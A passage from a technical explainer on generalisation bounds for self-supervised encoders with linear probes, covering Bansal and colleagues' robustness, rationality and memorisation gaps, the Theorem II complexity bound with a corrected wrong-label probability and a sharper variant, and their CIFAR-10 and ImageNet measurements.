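where the three gaps are the brackets in the same order, with a minimum of zero. The robustness gap is the accuracy lost on the training images because of the noise. The memorisation gap is how much worse the classifier does on mislabelled images than on the training set as a whole. The rationality gap is how much better it does on mislabelled training images than on new ones.

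Bansal and colleagues call this the RRM bound, after the three gaps. It holds for every learning algorithm and every η because it follows from arithmetic alone. It also holds when the training and test images come from different distributions, since the test images appear only in the last bracket.

The following example uses SimCLR's real training and test accuracies, but the probe's noisy accuracies are illustrative. The second classifier is a network trained end to end on labels that fits every label it gets, with η = 5%.

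| | Probe | Network that fits every label |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 94% | 100% |
| Train(η) | 93% | 95.5% |
| NTrain(η) | 90% | 0% |
| Test | 92% | 86% |
| Robustness gap | 1 | 4.5 |
| Memorisation gap | 3 | 95.5 |
| Rationality gap | 0 | 0 |
| RRM bound | 4 | 100 |
| Actual generalisation gap | 2 | 14 |

The bound is close to the actual generalisation gap for the probe but vacuous for the network, which misclassifies every mislabelled training image but still classifies most new images correctly.

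The rationality gap includes the test accuracy, so measuring it requires labelled test images. Anyone who has those can measure the generalisation gap directly. The RRM bound can therefore help explain where a generalisation gap comes from, but it can't replace a test set. Bansal and colleagues prove a bound only on the memorisation gap and assume that the other two gaps are small.

Lowering the noise level η usually reduces the robustness gap, but it worsens Bansal et al.'s bound on the memorisation gap.

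### An encoder that works only on its training images

The rationality assumption is necessary because the encoder can be bad even when the probe is simple. Given an encoder r with good features, a large enough network could represent something close to a second encoder, r′, that equals r on the training images and their altered copies and is zero everywhere else. Both encoders have the same pretraining loss on the training set.

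r and r′ give the same features on the training images, so fitting a probe on either gives the same result. In the example, Train, Train(η) and NTrain(η) remain at 94%, 93% and 90%, so the robustness and memorisation gaps are still 1 and 3 points. But r′ gives every new image the same features, so the probe predicts the same class for all of them and its test accuracy falls to 10%. The rationality gap is now 80 points, and the RRM bound of 84 points equals the actual generalisation gap.

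No real encoder is this extreme, but some do encode their training images differently from other images. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, split ImageNet's training images into three parts, pretrained one encoder on the first part and another on the second, and kept the third for reference. They then cropped photos from the first part to show only the background, and guessed the missing object from the labels of the reference images with the most similar features.

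The second encoder was not trained on these photos, so it could guess only from general patterns, such as water birds appearing near water. The first encoder could do better by associating a particular background with a particular object. Meehan and colleagues could reconstruct the black swan in one training photo from a patch of water in the same photo.

The effect occurred with several pretraining methods. It could keep growing with longer training even when linear probes showed no increase in overfitting. However, most measurements used the output of the projector, a small extra network that researchers usually remove before fitting a probe, so the effect on the features that probes use may be smaller.

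This kind of memory is different from what the memorisation gap measures, which is memorisation of labels, because an encoder trained without labels can't have memorised wrong ones. If the encoder computes more informative features for its training images, the mislabelled images benefit too, which increases the rationality gap.

The déjà vu test for memorisation requires class labels and an encoder trained with cropping. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) defines memorisation from the features alone, so that the definition applies to other encoders and tasks, and concludes that such memorisation improves downstream performance.

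### Is a wrong label worse than none?

In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, a blog post about their results, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak explain why they expect the rationality gap to be small. Suppose x is a photo of a dog. A classifier trained with x labelled "cat" should be no more likely to call x a dog than one that never saw x. They call an algorithm with a large rationality gap "irrational".

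When the features are fixed in advance, part of this can be proved. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *RATT*, show it for a linear classifier fitted by least squares, with or without a penalty on large weights. Let the two classes be +1 and −1, and let s be the score that a training point would get if we left it out and fitted the classifier to all the others. Adding the point with label y changes its score to

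(1 − h)s + hy,

where h is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the point's influence on its own score. The label pulls the score towards itself. If a dog has true label +1, s = 0.05 and h = 0.1, the wrong label −1 changes the score to 0.045 − 0.1 = −0.055, which turns a correct prediction into a mistake. If s was already negative, the new score is negative too. A wrong label can therefore never correct a mistake on its own point.

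Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for two-class problems when training picks the classifier with the fewest training mistakes from a fixed set. Up to sampling error, the chosen classifier is at least as accurate on new points as on mislabelled training points. With 10,000 randomly labelled points, this error is below 2 percentage points with 95% confidence.

These results compare mislabelled points with new points for a classifier fitted to noisy labels, while the rationality gap uses the test accuracy of a classifier fitted to the original labels. This should seldom matter, since noise usually lowers test accuracy. A more important difference is that r′ violates the assumption of a fixed class, because the encoder depends on the training images and so the available classifiers do too.

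A mislabelled training image differs from a new image in two ways. It has a wrong label, and the encoder has seen it before. To separate these effects, let Seen be the accuracy on images that the encoder trained on but the probe did not. Then

NTrain(η) − Test = [NTrain(η) − Seen] + [Seen − Test].

The dog-and-cat argument is about the first bracket, and the least-squares result shows that this bracket should not be positive. Neither bounds the second bracket, which is where r′ fails. If Seen is 92% in the example, the first bracket is −2 points and the second is 82 points. Researchers could measure the second bracket by withholding some of the pretraining images from the probe.

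### A bound from random labels on unlabelled data

Garg and colleagues use their results to bound the test error without labelled test data. They give random labels to a fresh batch of unlabelled examples, add these to the labelled training set and train as usual. For two classes, they prove that

test error ≤ error on the original training data + 1 − 2 × (error on the randomly labelled data) + sampling error.

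A classifier that ignores the random labels gets about half of them wrong, so the middle term of the bound is near zero. With 5% error on the original data and 48% on the random labels, the test error is at most 9% plus the sampling error. If the classifier fits all the random labels, the bound is at least 100%, so it is vacuous.

For deep networks, Garg and colleagues have to assume that the network fits the mislabelled training points at least as well as it would fit new mislabelled points. This assumption plays much the same role as rationality. The bound held in all their experiments. For BERT fine-tuned on film reviews, it predicted an accuracy of at least 79.8%, and the true accuracy was 88.04%.

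The encoder r′ would violate the assumption. If pretraining includes the randomly labelled images, r′ gives them good features too. A probe could then classify them by their true class, ignore the random labels and make few mistakes on the original data. The formula would predict a low test error, but the probe would be guessing on new images.

### Performance on the table

Bansal and colleagues can't rule out a large rationality gap, but they prove that an algorithm with one can be improved on. If the training and test images are drawn independently from the same distribution, another algorithm can reach a test accuracy of about NTrain(η).

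Let T be the original algorithm, including its pretraining. The new algorithm classifies an image x as follows.

1. Replace a randomly chosen training image with x, and give x a uniformly random label.
2. Add η-noise to the other labels, as in the noisy experiment.
3. Run T from the beginning on this training set, and use the resulting classifier to predict the class of x.

With k classes, the random label is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k. When it is wrong, x is in the same position as a mislabelled image in the η-noisy experiment, so the prediction is correct with probability NTrain(η). The random label is right with probability 1/k, which should make a correct prediction at least as likely. The new algorithm's test accuracy is therefore at least NTrain(η).

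Applying this procedure to r′ raises the test accuracy from 10% to at least 90%, because the new image is now one of the training images and r′ gives it good features. More generally, NTrain(η) is at least the original training accuracy minus the robustness and memorisation gaps. If those two gaps are small, some algorithm generalises well whether or not T is rational.

Classifying CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images one at a time this way would take 10,000 pretraining runs, but batching them takes far fewer. If each place in the training set has a 5% chance of receiving a test image with a random label, and all the other labels stay the same, the resulting training set has exactly the same distribution as the one in the noisy experiment. One run can then classify about 2,500 test images, so the whole test set takes about four runs. Every later batch of images needs another run, however, whereas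 an ordinary probe can classify a new image immediately.

The proof also depends on the training and test images having the same distribution. If the training photos are cropped and recoloured but the test photos are unaltered, test photos inserted into the training set are unlike the rest, so good accuracy on mislabelled training images no longer implies good accuracy on them. The RRM bound still holds, but a large rationality gap no longer shows that a better algorithm exists.

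The theorem gives a reason to avoid irrational algorithms, but it doesn't show that any particular algorithm, such as SimCLR, is rational. A designer might well accept a rationality gap of a few points to avoid repeating pretraining for every batch.

### When noise changes what an algorithm does

The robustness assumption is also necessary. Bansal and colleagues describe an algorithm that checks whether its training labels are noisy. If they are clean, it memorises them and classifies new images no better than chance. If they are noisy, it outputs the same class for every image. With ten equally common classes, Train is 100% and the other three accuracies are 10%. The memorisation and rationality gaps are therefore zero, and the robustness gap accounts for all 90 points of the generalisation gap.

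But a large robustness gap doesn't always mean poor generalisation. Suppose each input is a string of bits and the label says whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. With clean labels, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, finds the subset and classifies every new string correctly. If a few per cent of the labels are wrong, the equations contradict each other. The problem is then called learning parity with noise, and nobody knows an efficient way to do much better than guessing. So the robustness gap is about 50 points even though the generalisation gap is zero.

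The difficulty here is computational. An algorithm that tried every subset and kept the one with the fewest mistakes would cope well with noise, and Bansal and colleagues prove this for any fixed class of classifiers. Suppose the best classifier for the true labels is wrong on a fraction a of the training set. On average, noise changes at most a fraction η of the labels, so this classifier disagrees with at most a fraction a + η of the noisy labels. The best classifier for the noisy labels disagrees with no more than that, and measuring it against the true labels instead adds at most another η. Its error on the true labels is therefore at most a + 2η, so the robustness gap is at most 2η, or 10 percentage points when η = 5%.

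Their second result is for linear classifiers fitted by least squares, which are easy to compute. Such a classifier gives each class a score, and its targets are 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. Suppose it classifies a fraction p of the training points correctly, with the right class ahead of every other by at least γ. After refitting with noisy labels, the expected fraction of correct predictions is at least

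p − 4η/γ².

To prove this, we treat all the targets as one long vector. Each changed label adds 2 to the squared length of the difference between the noisy and clean targets, so this squared length is at most 2ηn on average. Least squares projects the targets onto a subspace, which can't lengthen the difference, so the same bound holds for the scores. Overturning a lead of γ requires a squared change of at least γ²/2 in that point's scores, so noise can overturn at most 4ηn/γ² predictions on average.

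With η = 5%, the loss is at most 20 points if the lead is 1 and at most 80 if the lead is 0.5, and a bound of 80 is almost useless. The squared length of the noise is a pessimistic measure because much of the noise usually lies outside the subspace, where it has no effect on the fitted scores.

Both results apply to SSS algorithms even when the images are reused. Changing the labels doesn't change the encoder, so the original and noisy probes use the same features for the same images. For an SSS algorithm, the effect of reusing images appears only in the rationality gap.

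### Whether the assumptions remove the difficulty

Bansal and colleagues argue that assuming robustness and rationality does not amount to assuming a small generalisation gap, because both conditions also hold for networks trained throughout on labels, including networks with large gaps. The difference between this kind of training and self-supervised pretraining must therefore lie in memorisation.

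This reply is logically correct, and the network in the earlier example illustrates it. But that network's rationality gap is zero because it fits every wrong label, which makes its NTrain(η) 0%, and no test accuracy can be lower than that. The zero gap therefore does not show whether the network treats its training images specially.

The problem can't stay hidden in this way with a simple probe. If the probe's robustness and memorisation gaps are small, NTrain(η) is close to Train, so the rationality gap is close to the generalisation gap whenever the generalisation gap is large. With r′, the rationality gap was 80 points and the generalisation gap was 84. So for an SSS algorithm whose other two gaps are small, assuming a small rationality gap is nearly the same as assuming good generalisation.

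The decomposition still narrows the problem. A simple probe limits one way of overfitting, so any large remaining gap must come from sensitivity to label noise or from better performance on images seen in training. In their blog post, Bansal and colleagues list rigorous bounds on robustness and rationality as an open problem. One approach to rationality would be to show that leaving an image out of pretraining barely changes how a probe classifies it. That depends on how the encoder is trained, and a simple probe can't guarantee it.

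## Bounding memorisation by the complexity of the simple classifier

A linear probe has far fewer adjustable numbers than a deep network, so it should have little room to memorise wrong labels. Theorem II of Bansal and colleagues turns this intuition into a bound on the memorisation gap, which compares accuracy on all training images with accuracy on the mislabelled ones. For n training images and noise level η,

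memorisation gap ≤ √(C/2n) / η,

where C is the complexity of the probe in nats. The size of the encoder does not appear in the bound, and the pretext task can be anything. If C stays fixed while n grows, the bound tends to zero.

### Three measures of complexity

Bansal and colleagues define C in three ways. All three describe the noisy experiment after pretraining, with the features and true labels fixed. The only randomness comes from the label noise and the fitting procedure, which might start from random weights.

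- **Description length** is the entropy of the fitted probe g, written H(g). It is roughly the average length of the shortest record of which probe the fitting produced.
- **Prediction complexity** is the mutual information between the probe's prediction for an image and that image's noisy label, summed over all n images.
- **Deviation complexity** pools the images. Number the k classes from 0 to k − 1. Let N be an image's noisy label minus its true label, and let Δ be the probe's prediction minus the true label, both modulo k. Pick an image at random without recording which one it is. The deviation complexity is n times I(Δ;N).

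N is zero when the label is correct, and Δ is zero when the prediction is correct. Δ equals N on every image if the probe reproduces every label it is given, and is independent of N if the noise does not affect the probe.

Deviation complexity is never larger than prediction complexity, which is never larger than description length. A bound in terms of deviation complexity therefore holds for the other two.

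The differences can be large. Suppose the fitting procedure ignores the labels and tosses a coin to choose between two probes. The description length is ln 2, but the prediction complexity is zero because the predictions contain no information about the labels. Now suppose there are two classes, and a probe copies the noisy label on half of the images and predicts its opposite on the other half. Each prediction completely determines its label, so the prediction complexity is as large as it can be. The deviation complexity and the memorisation gap are both zero, because they are averages over images, and a wrong label produces a mistake on one half of the images and a correct answer on the other.

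### Why the measures come in this order

Let pᵢ be the prediction for image i and Nᵢ the noise in its label. The true label is fixed, so the noisy label and Nᵢ determine each other, which gives I(pᵢ; noisy label) = I(pᵢ; Nᵢ). Proving the rest of the first inequality takes three steps.

1. The features are fixed, so anyone who knows g can compute pᵢ. Hence I(pᵢ; Nᵢ) ≤ I(g; Nᵢ).
2. The noise in different labels is independent. What g reveals about each Nᵢ separately therefore adds up to at most what it reveals about all of them together, I(g; N₁, …, Nₙ).
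3. A random quantity can't reveal more information than it contains, so this is at most H(g).

The second inequality holds because the deviation complexity does not use the identity of the picked image. The prediction complexity divided by n is the average of I(Δᵢ; Nᵢ) over images, which equals H(N) minus the remaining uncertainty about N given both Δ and the image. The deviation complexity divided by n is H(N) minus the remaining uncertainty given only Δ. Not knowing the image cannot lower this uncertainty on average, so the deviation complexity is at most the prediction complexity.

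### The proof of Theorem II

For a training image drawn at random in the noisy experiment, let Z be 1 if the probe predicts the image's true label and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 if the image received a wrong label and 0 otherwise. The average of Z is Train(η), and its average over the cases with B = 1 is NTrain(η). The memorisation gap is Train(η) − NTrain(η), or zero if that is negative.

1. Δ determines Z and N determines B. Discarding detail can't increase mutual information, so I(Z;B) ≤ I(Δ;N) = C/n.
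2. I(Z;B) is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of Z and B and the distribution they would have if they were independent. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between these two distributions by at most √(I(Z;B)/2).
3. Take the event that Z = 1 and B = 1, a correct prediction on a mislabelled image. If q is the probability of a wrong label, the event has probability q × NTrain(η) in the experiment, and it would have probability q × Train(η) under independence. The two differ by q times the memorisation gap.
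4. Dividing by q gives a memorisation gap of at most √(C/2n)/q.

This argument applies to one fixed set of features and labels. Bansal and colleagues extend it to a random training set by averaging both sides of the bound over possible training sets. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, so the theorem holds with the average C.

The bound doesn't depend on the encoder's complexity because researchers add the label noise after pretraining. Pretraining uses no labels, so the features carry no information about which labels are wrong. Any dependence between predictions and noise must therefore arise when the probe is fitted. In a network trained on labels from start to finish, the noise can affect every weight. The theorem still holds if we treat the whole network as the probe and the raw images as its features, but C then measures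 the complexity of the whole network.

The theorem removes the encoder's complexity from the bound, but the encoder can still affect C through its features. If it gave every training image its own feature, a linear probe could fit any labels, and the measured C would be large.

The proof also assumes that the noise is independent across samples, but it doesn't assume this of the images. The bound therefore still holds when images are reused, and n can include augmented copies. If each CIFAR-10 image appears in ten versions, each with its own noisy label, n is 500,000, and the bound for a given C is about a third as large as it would be without the extra copies.

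### The probability of a wrong label

In the 2020 preprint, Bansal and colleagues set q equal to η in the last step. But with k classes, a random replacement label is right with probability 1/k, so the correct value is q = η(1 − 1/k).

For ten classes and η = 5%, q is 4.5%, and every numerical value of the bound should be a ninth larger. The correction is only 0.1% with a thousand classes and is largest with two, where it doubles the bound. The theorem's first statement leaves out constants and is correct, so the mistake affects only the explicit formula and the figures computed from it. The calculations below use the paper's formula, with η in the denominator, unless otherwise noted.

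### What the formula gives on CIFAR-10

With n = 50,000 and η = 0.05, the bound is √(C/250), which is below 100% only if C is below 250 nats. With the correct q, C must be below about 200 nats.

With SimCLR's 2,048 features and ten classes, the classifier has 20,480 weights, not counting offsets. Even under the severe restriction that each weight takes one of two values, the description length could be as much as 20,480 bits, or about 14,200 nats, which gives a bound of 754%. Making the bound informative would take about 2.8 million labelled images.

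| Case | C (nats) | Bound on the memorisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two fixed probes | at most 0.69 | 5.3% |
| SimCLR probe, C inferred from the reported bound | 6.2 | 15.75% |
| Limit for an informative bound | 250 | 100% |
| Classifier that copies every noisy label | 14,120 | 752% |
| 20,480 weights at one bit each | 14,200 | 754% |

The classifier that copies every label has the largest deviation complexity possible, because I(Δ;N) can't exceed H(N), which is 0.282 nats here. Counting one bit per weight gives a bound slightly above this maximum. Every classifier satisfies that bound, including those that memorise everything, so it doesn't show that the SimCLR probe memorises any less.

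Yet Bansal and colleagues report a bound of 15.75% for SimCLR. Solving the formula for C gives about 6 nats, less than a two-thousandth of the value from counting weights. The paper's informative figures depend on measuring the deviation complexity of fitted probes, because a linear probe's small parameter count isn't enough to produce them. A classifier is therefore "simple" here only if fitting it to noisy labels barely changes it.

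If C is the description length, Theorem II's bound has the same leading term as the countable-hypothesis bound for fresh images, but divided by η. With η = 0.05, this makes Theorem II's bound 20 times as large.

### Measuring the complexity

Of the three measures, description length is the hardest to evaluate because it requires the best possible compression of the probe. Prediction complexity requires a separate estimate for each image. With η = 5% and ten classes, a given image receives a wrong label only about once in 22 runs, so each estimate might need hundreds of runs. Deviation complexity pools all the images into one k-by-k table of Δ and N values, and Bansal and colleagues chose it for their experiments because it needs fewer runs.

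A single run is still not enough to estimate values as small as 6 nats. If you estimate mutual information from the observed frequencies, chance fluctuations make independent variables look slightly dependent. For a ten-by-ten table, this adds about (10 − 1)²/2, or 40 nats, to the estimate of C. A probe that was independent of the noise would then appear to have a bound of about 40%. Pooling 20 runs with fresh noise would reduce the excess to about 2 nats.

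Too few repetitions tend to make the bound look worse than it is, because the error is upwards on average. But any such estimate requires evaluating the fitted probe on data, so unlike a parameter count, it can't guarantee in advance that a new encoder and probe will have a small memorisation gap.

### How much the division by η costs

In their blog post, Bansal and colleagues call the complexity bound "far from tight". Part of the looseness comes from how the proof uses Pinsker's inequality.

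The illustrative probe from the RRM bound has 93% accuracy on all training images and 90% on the mislabelled ones, so its memorisation gap is 3 points. These two accuracies and q = 4.5% determine I(Z;B), which is 0.00029 nats. By step 1, C is at least 50,000 times this, or 14.6 nats. The formula therefore can't give a bound below 24%, even with an exact measurement of C.

Steps 2 and 3 use a single event in the joint distribution. A sharper version applies Pinsker's inequality separately to the mislabelled images and to the rest. If the memorisation gap is D, accuracy on the mislabelled images differs from overall accuracy by D. Accuracy on the rest must then differ by qD/(1 − q) in the other direction. I(Z;B) is the average of the two KL divergences from the overall distribution of Z, so

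I(Z;B) ≥ q × 2D² + (1 − q) × 2(qD/(1 − q))² = 2qD²/(1 − q).

Rearranging and using I(Z;B) ≤ C/n gives

D ≤ √( (1 − q)C / (2qn) ).

This bound divides by about √η for small η, whereas Theorem II divides by η. On CIFAR-10 with 5% noise, it is now below 100% only if C is below about 4,700 nats. For the 3-point gap, the smallest possible bound falls from 24% to 5.6%. With the correct q and the inferred C of 6.2 nats, SimCLR's memorisation gap would be at most 3.6%, less than a quarter of the reported bound.

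For SimCLR's probe, counting weights gives a complexity of 14,200 nats and a bound of 174%, which is still vacuous. A ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so a probe on them has 5,120 weights. At one bit per weight, the sharper bound is 87%, which is hardly useful, though not vacuous.

### Choosing the noise level

Researchers can choose the noise level η. More noise makes the denominator in Theorem II larger but weakens the guarantee on the robustness gap. For a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest training mistakes, the gap is guaranteed to be at most 2η.

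The table shows this trade-off for a probe whose two noisy accuracies are held fixed at 93% and 90%. In practice they would change with the noise, so the rows show only the effect of the formulas.

| Noise level η | Lowest possible value of Theorem II's bound | Lowest possible value of the sharper bound | Guarantee on the robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 5.6% | 2 points |
| 5% | 24% | 5.6% | 10 points |
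| 20% | 13% | 5.6% | 40 points |

Theorem II's bound gets worse as η falls, though more slowly than 1/η because C falls too. Of these three noise levels, 5% gives the smallest sum of Theorem II's bound and the robustness guarantee. The sharper bound hardly depends on η, so less noise is better under that bound.

However, very low noise makes the memorisation gap harder to measure. With η = 5%, CIFAR-10 has about 2,250 mislabelled images, and an accuracy of 90% on them has a standard error of 0.6 points. With η = 1%, there are about 450, and the standard error rises to 1.4 points.

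This sampling error matters because Theorem II bounds the expected difference between the two noisy accuracies, and the gap in one noisy run can be larger. The countable-hypothesis bound instead holds for the particular classifier that training found, with a stated probability such as 95%. However, Theorem II applies to a single fixed dataset such as CIFAR-10. The average is only over the noise and the fitting, so the theorem doesn't need to treat the dataset as a draw from a larger population.

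### The difference from Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well the best classifier in a class fits random labels, whereas the C in Theorem II depends on what one fitting procedure does. For example, a procedure that always predicts "dog" has a C of zero, even if the class it chooses from contains every labelling of the training images and so has a Rademacher complexity of 1.

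For the same reason, the failure of the SimCLR and AMDIM probes to fit random labels doesn't prove that the Rademacher complexity is small. That complexity depends on the probe that fits random labels best, and another probe on the same features might fit more of them than these did.

The amount of noise also differs, since Rademacher complexity uses completely random labels, whereas the noisy experiment leaves most labels intact. A procedure with a small C at η = 5% may ignore a few exceptions to a clear pattern, yet still fit noise as well as it can when there is no pattern.

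Both quantities are the same for the encoder r′ as for r, because they depend only on the training images' features, which the two encoders share. Unlike Theorem II, a standard Rademacher bound would limit the test error, but it doesn't apply when both stages use the same images.

### Information-theoretic bounds on the whole gap

Other researchers have used mutual information to bound the generalisation gap directly. Bansal and colleagues cite Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), whose analysis starts with 2n labelled examples arranged in n pairs. For each pair, a coin toss decides which example goes into the training set, and the other is left for testing. If the trained classifier reveals little about the coin tosses, it can't treat the training examples very differently from the others. Let I be the information that the classifier gives about the tosses when the pairs are known. Then the expected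 generalisation gap is at most

√(2I/n).

This bound doesn't divide by a noise level or assume robustness or rationality. However, I includes the encoder, because the coin tosses also decide which images the encoder trains on. The encoder r′ gives zero features to every image outside its training set, so its features reveal every toss. I then takes its largest value, n ln 2, and the bound is 118%, which is vacuous, as it should be for a classifier that only guesses on new images.

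A real encoder might reveal many of the tosses and still generalise well, because I includes traces of training images, like those that Meehan and colleagues found, even when they don't affect the predictions. The bound still holds if I includes only the information in the final predictions for the 2n examples, which excludes traces that don't affect those predictions.

Haghifam (2023), *Information-Theoretic Measures of Generalization in Machine Learning*, covers this family of measures at book length. For an SSS algorithm, estimating I requires pretraining the encoder again for each new set of coin tosses, because the tosses change the pretraining images. New label noise doesn't change the encoder, so estimating C requires only training another probe.

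## What the three gaps measure in practice

A linear probe on SimCLR features is 1.97 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10's training images than on its test images. Bansal and colleagues divided this gap into 0.22 points of robustness, 0.78 of memorisation and 0.97 of rationality. They measured the same three gaps for 22 set-ups on CIFAR-10 and 22 on ImageNet, each combining a pretraining method, a network and a choice about augmentation.

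### The experiments

For ImageNet, Bansal and colleagues mostly used encoders released by other researchers. They trained their own for CIFAR-10, without trying to maximise accuracy. Most of the methods were contrastive and differed mainly in their choice of positive pairs. CMC, for example, pairs a picture's brightness with its colours, and PiRL pairs a picture with a copy cut into nine shuffled patches. BigBiGAN instead trains an encoder alongside a network that generates images.

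Bansal et al. fitted the probes by regularised least squares and used 5% label noise. Theorem II bounds the memorisation gap in terms of a complexity C. To estimate C, they repeated the noisy fit with fresh noise, 20 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on ImageNet. In the augmented set-ups, the probe trained on ten randomly altered copies of each image, each with its own noisy label.

The table shows selected results in percentage points. "Aug." marks augmented set-ups, and the Theorem II column gives the bound on the memorisation gap.

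| Encoder | Generalisation gap | Robustness | Rationality | Memorisation | RRM bound | Theorem II | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | | |
| MoCo v2, ResNet-18, aug. | −7.35 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 3.47 | 67.19% |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.97 | 15.75 | 92.00% |
| AMDIM, own encoder | 6.68 | 2.08 | 0 | 5.69 | 7.77 | 70.52 | 87.38% |
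| AMDIM, own encoder, aug. | 4.43 | 0.68 | 3.39 | 0.36 | 4.43 | 10.32 | 87.33% |
| AMDIM, ResNet-101 | 12.46 | 1.22 | 0 | 14.26 | 15.49 | 100 | 62.43% |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | | |
| SimCLRv2, ResNet-101 | 11.02 | 0.74 | 2.78 | 7.51 | 11.02 | not computed | 76.72% |
| SimCLRv2, ResNet-101, aug. | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 47.90 | 77.24% |
| PiRL, ResNet-50, aug. | 6.23 | 0.29 | 4.95 | 0.99 | 6.23 | not computed | 60.56% |
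| BigBiGAN, ResNet-50 | 29.60 | 3.13 | 1.27 | 25.19 | 29.60 | not computed | 50.24% |

### Why the sum matches the gap

Without augmentation, the RRM bound is within 4 points of the true gap in every set-up. It is off by more, up to 7.6 points, only in augmented set-ups with a negative generalisation gap, which the bound can't match because it is never negative. In 18 of the 22 ImageNet set-ups, the bound and the gap are equal to the last digit. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because, without the rule that replaces negative values with zero, the three differences add up to the generalisation gap for any classifier. The bound can exceed the gap only when one of these differences is negative.

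In these experiments, only the rationality gap was ever negative. For AMDIM with a ResNet-101, the probe did 3 points worse on mislabelled training images than on new images, as Bansal and colleagues expected, so the bound is 3 points too high.

The memorisation gap made up more than half of the sum of the three gaps in all 15 ImageNet set-ups without augmentation. The robustness gap was at most 3.13 points in any set-up and usually below 1.5.

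The rationality gap was zero in 8 of the 12 CIFAR-10 set-ups without augmentation and below 1 point in the other four. On ImageNet it was positive in 14 of 15 set-ups, typically between 2 and 3 points, which means the probes classified mislabelled training images better than new ones. Sampling error is too small to explain this gap. It is only about a quarter of a point, because ImageNet has 50,000 test images and 5% noise mislabels more than 60,000 training images.

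In Bansal and colleagues' tables, the more accurate probes tend to have larger rationality gaps, although the paper describes the gap as small "particularly for the better-performing" algorithms. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the most accurate probe had the largest rationality gap, 0.97 points, half of its generalisation gap. On ImageNet without augmentation, the two most accurate probes had rationality gaps of 2.7 and 2.8 points, and the two least accurate had gaps of 1.3 and 0.1 points.

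### How loose the theorem is

Theorem II's bounds are far above the measured memorisation gaps. The bound is 20 times the gap for SimCLR on CIFAR-10, 12 times for AMDIM's own encoder and 60 times for the augmented SimCLRv2 probe on ImageNet. For three AMDIM set-ups, the table lists a vacuous bound of 100. The CIFAR-10 bounds would be a ninth higher with the correct probability of a wrong label.

Some of this looseness comes from the proof. Applying Pinsker's inequality separately to the mislabelled images and the rest, with the same measured complexities, reduces the bound from 70.5% to about 16% for AMDIM's own encoder and from 47.9% to about 10% for SimCLRv2. In the experiments, more label noise also tightened Theorem II's bound and reduced the measured memorisation gap, but it increased the robustness gap.

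Bansal and colleagues computed the bound for only two ImageNet models because each estimate took so much computation. Both values, 46.9% and 47.9%, may be mostly estimation error. The upward bias in estimates of mutual information grows with the square of the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and 50 pooled runs, it adds about 10,000 nats to C unless the researchers correct for it. Even for a probe completely unaffected by the noise, the estimated bound would then be about 40%. Bansal and colleagues report that their ImageNet estimate was slow to converge, whereas the CIFAR-10 estimate settled within about 20 runs.

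### A small gap is not a small error

The lowest Theorem II value in either table, 3.47%, is for a MoCo v2 probe with a test error of 32.8%. Adding the probe's training error of 40.2% and its robustness gap to the Theorem II value gives a bound of 43.7% on the test error. For SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the Theorem II value is more than four times as high, but the training error is only 6%. The bound on the test error is 23%, and the true error is 8%.

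A high Theorem II value does not imply low accuracy on new images. The probe on AMDIM's own encoder has a value of 70.5% but is 20 points more accurate on new images than the MoCo v2 probe.

### What augmentation changes

Several set-ups that use data augmentation have a negative generalisation gap, because their training accuracy is averaged over cropped and recoloured copies, which are harder to classify than the unaltered test images.

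Augmentation reduced the memorisation gap in every matched pair of set-ups. For AMDIM's own encoder, the gap fell from 5.69 to 0.36 points, and the Theorem II bound fell from 70.5% to 10.3%. Ten times as many training examples would reduce the bound to 22% if C stayed the same. The rest of the improvement came from C, which fell from about 124 nats to 27. For SimCLR, C rose from about 6 nats to 11, so the bound's improvement from 15.75% to 6.63% came entirely from the number of examples.

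The effect on the rationality gap was mixed. It rose from 0 to 3.4 points for AMDIM's own encoder and from 1.7 to 5.0 for PiRL on ImageNet, but fell from 2.8 to 0 for SimCLRv2 with a ResNet-101. Bansal and colleagues attribute the increases to the growing difference between training and test images.

The way the label noise was assigned may also shrink the memorisation gap. If one augmented copy of a dog photo is labelled "cat", the other nine are usually still labelled "dog". The probe can learn the right answer from those copies, which raises its accuracy on the mislabelled one, so the experiment no longer compares a wrong label with no label. Augmentation may therefore shift some overfitting from the memorisation gap to the rationality gap, and a memorisation gap of 0.36 points does not mean that the probe hardly overfits. PiRL's rationality gap made up four fifths of its generalisation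 gap.

### Random labels and supervised networks

When all of CIFAR-10's training labels were random, the SimCLR probe fitted 22% of them and the AMDIM probe 18%. The number of features is enough to explain the SimCLR result, because a least-squares probe on 2,048 features of pure noise would fit about 24% of 50,000 random labels from ten classes. The experiment confirms that the probe is small compared with the dataset, but it is little evidence of what pretraining put into the features.

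Bansal and colleagues also trained three networks, including a ResNet-18, end to end on CIFAR-10 labels. These networks had small robustness and rationality gaps too, but much larger memorisation gaps than the probes. In their blog post, Bansal and colleagues report that as the share of random labels grows, supervised networks still reach 100% training accuracy while their test accuracy falls. With probes, training and test accuracy fall together, so training accuracy remains a useful guide to test accuracy.

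### Images the encoder has seen and the probe has not

A rationality gap combines the harm done by a wrong label with any advantage an example gets from having been in the pretraining set. Dubois and colleagues measured something very close to the second effect in their study of 169 encoders. They withheld 50,000 of ImageNet's training images from the probe but not from the encoder. They compared the probe's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on the test set, which neither the probe nor the encoder had seen, and called the difference the encoder generalisation error.

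The gap was about 3 points for most of the 169 encoders. It was between 3.0 and 3.7 for versions of MoCo with a ResNet-50, and mostly between 2.9 and 3.5 for SimCLR with the same network. The largest gap was 8.0, far smaller than that of an encoder like r′, which gives useful features only for its training images and would have a gap close to its whole accuracy.

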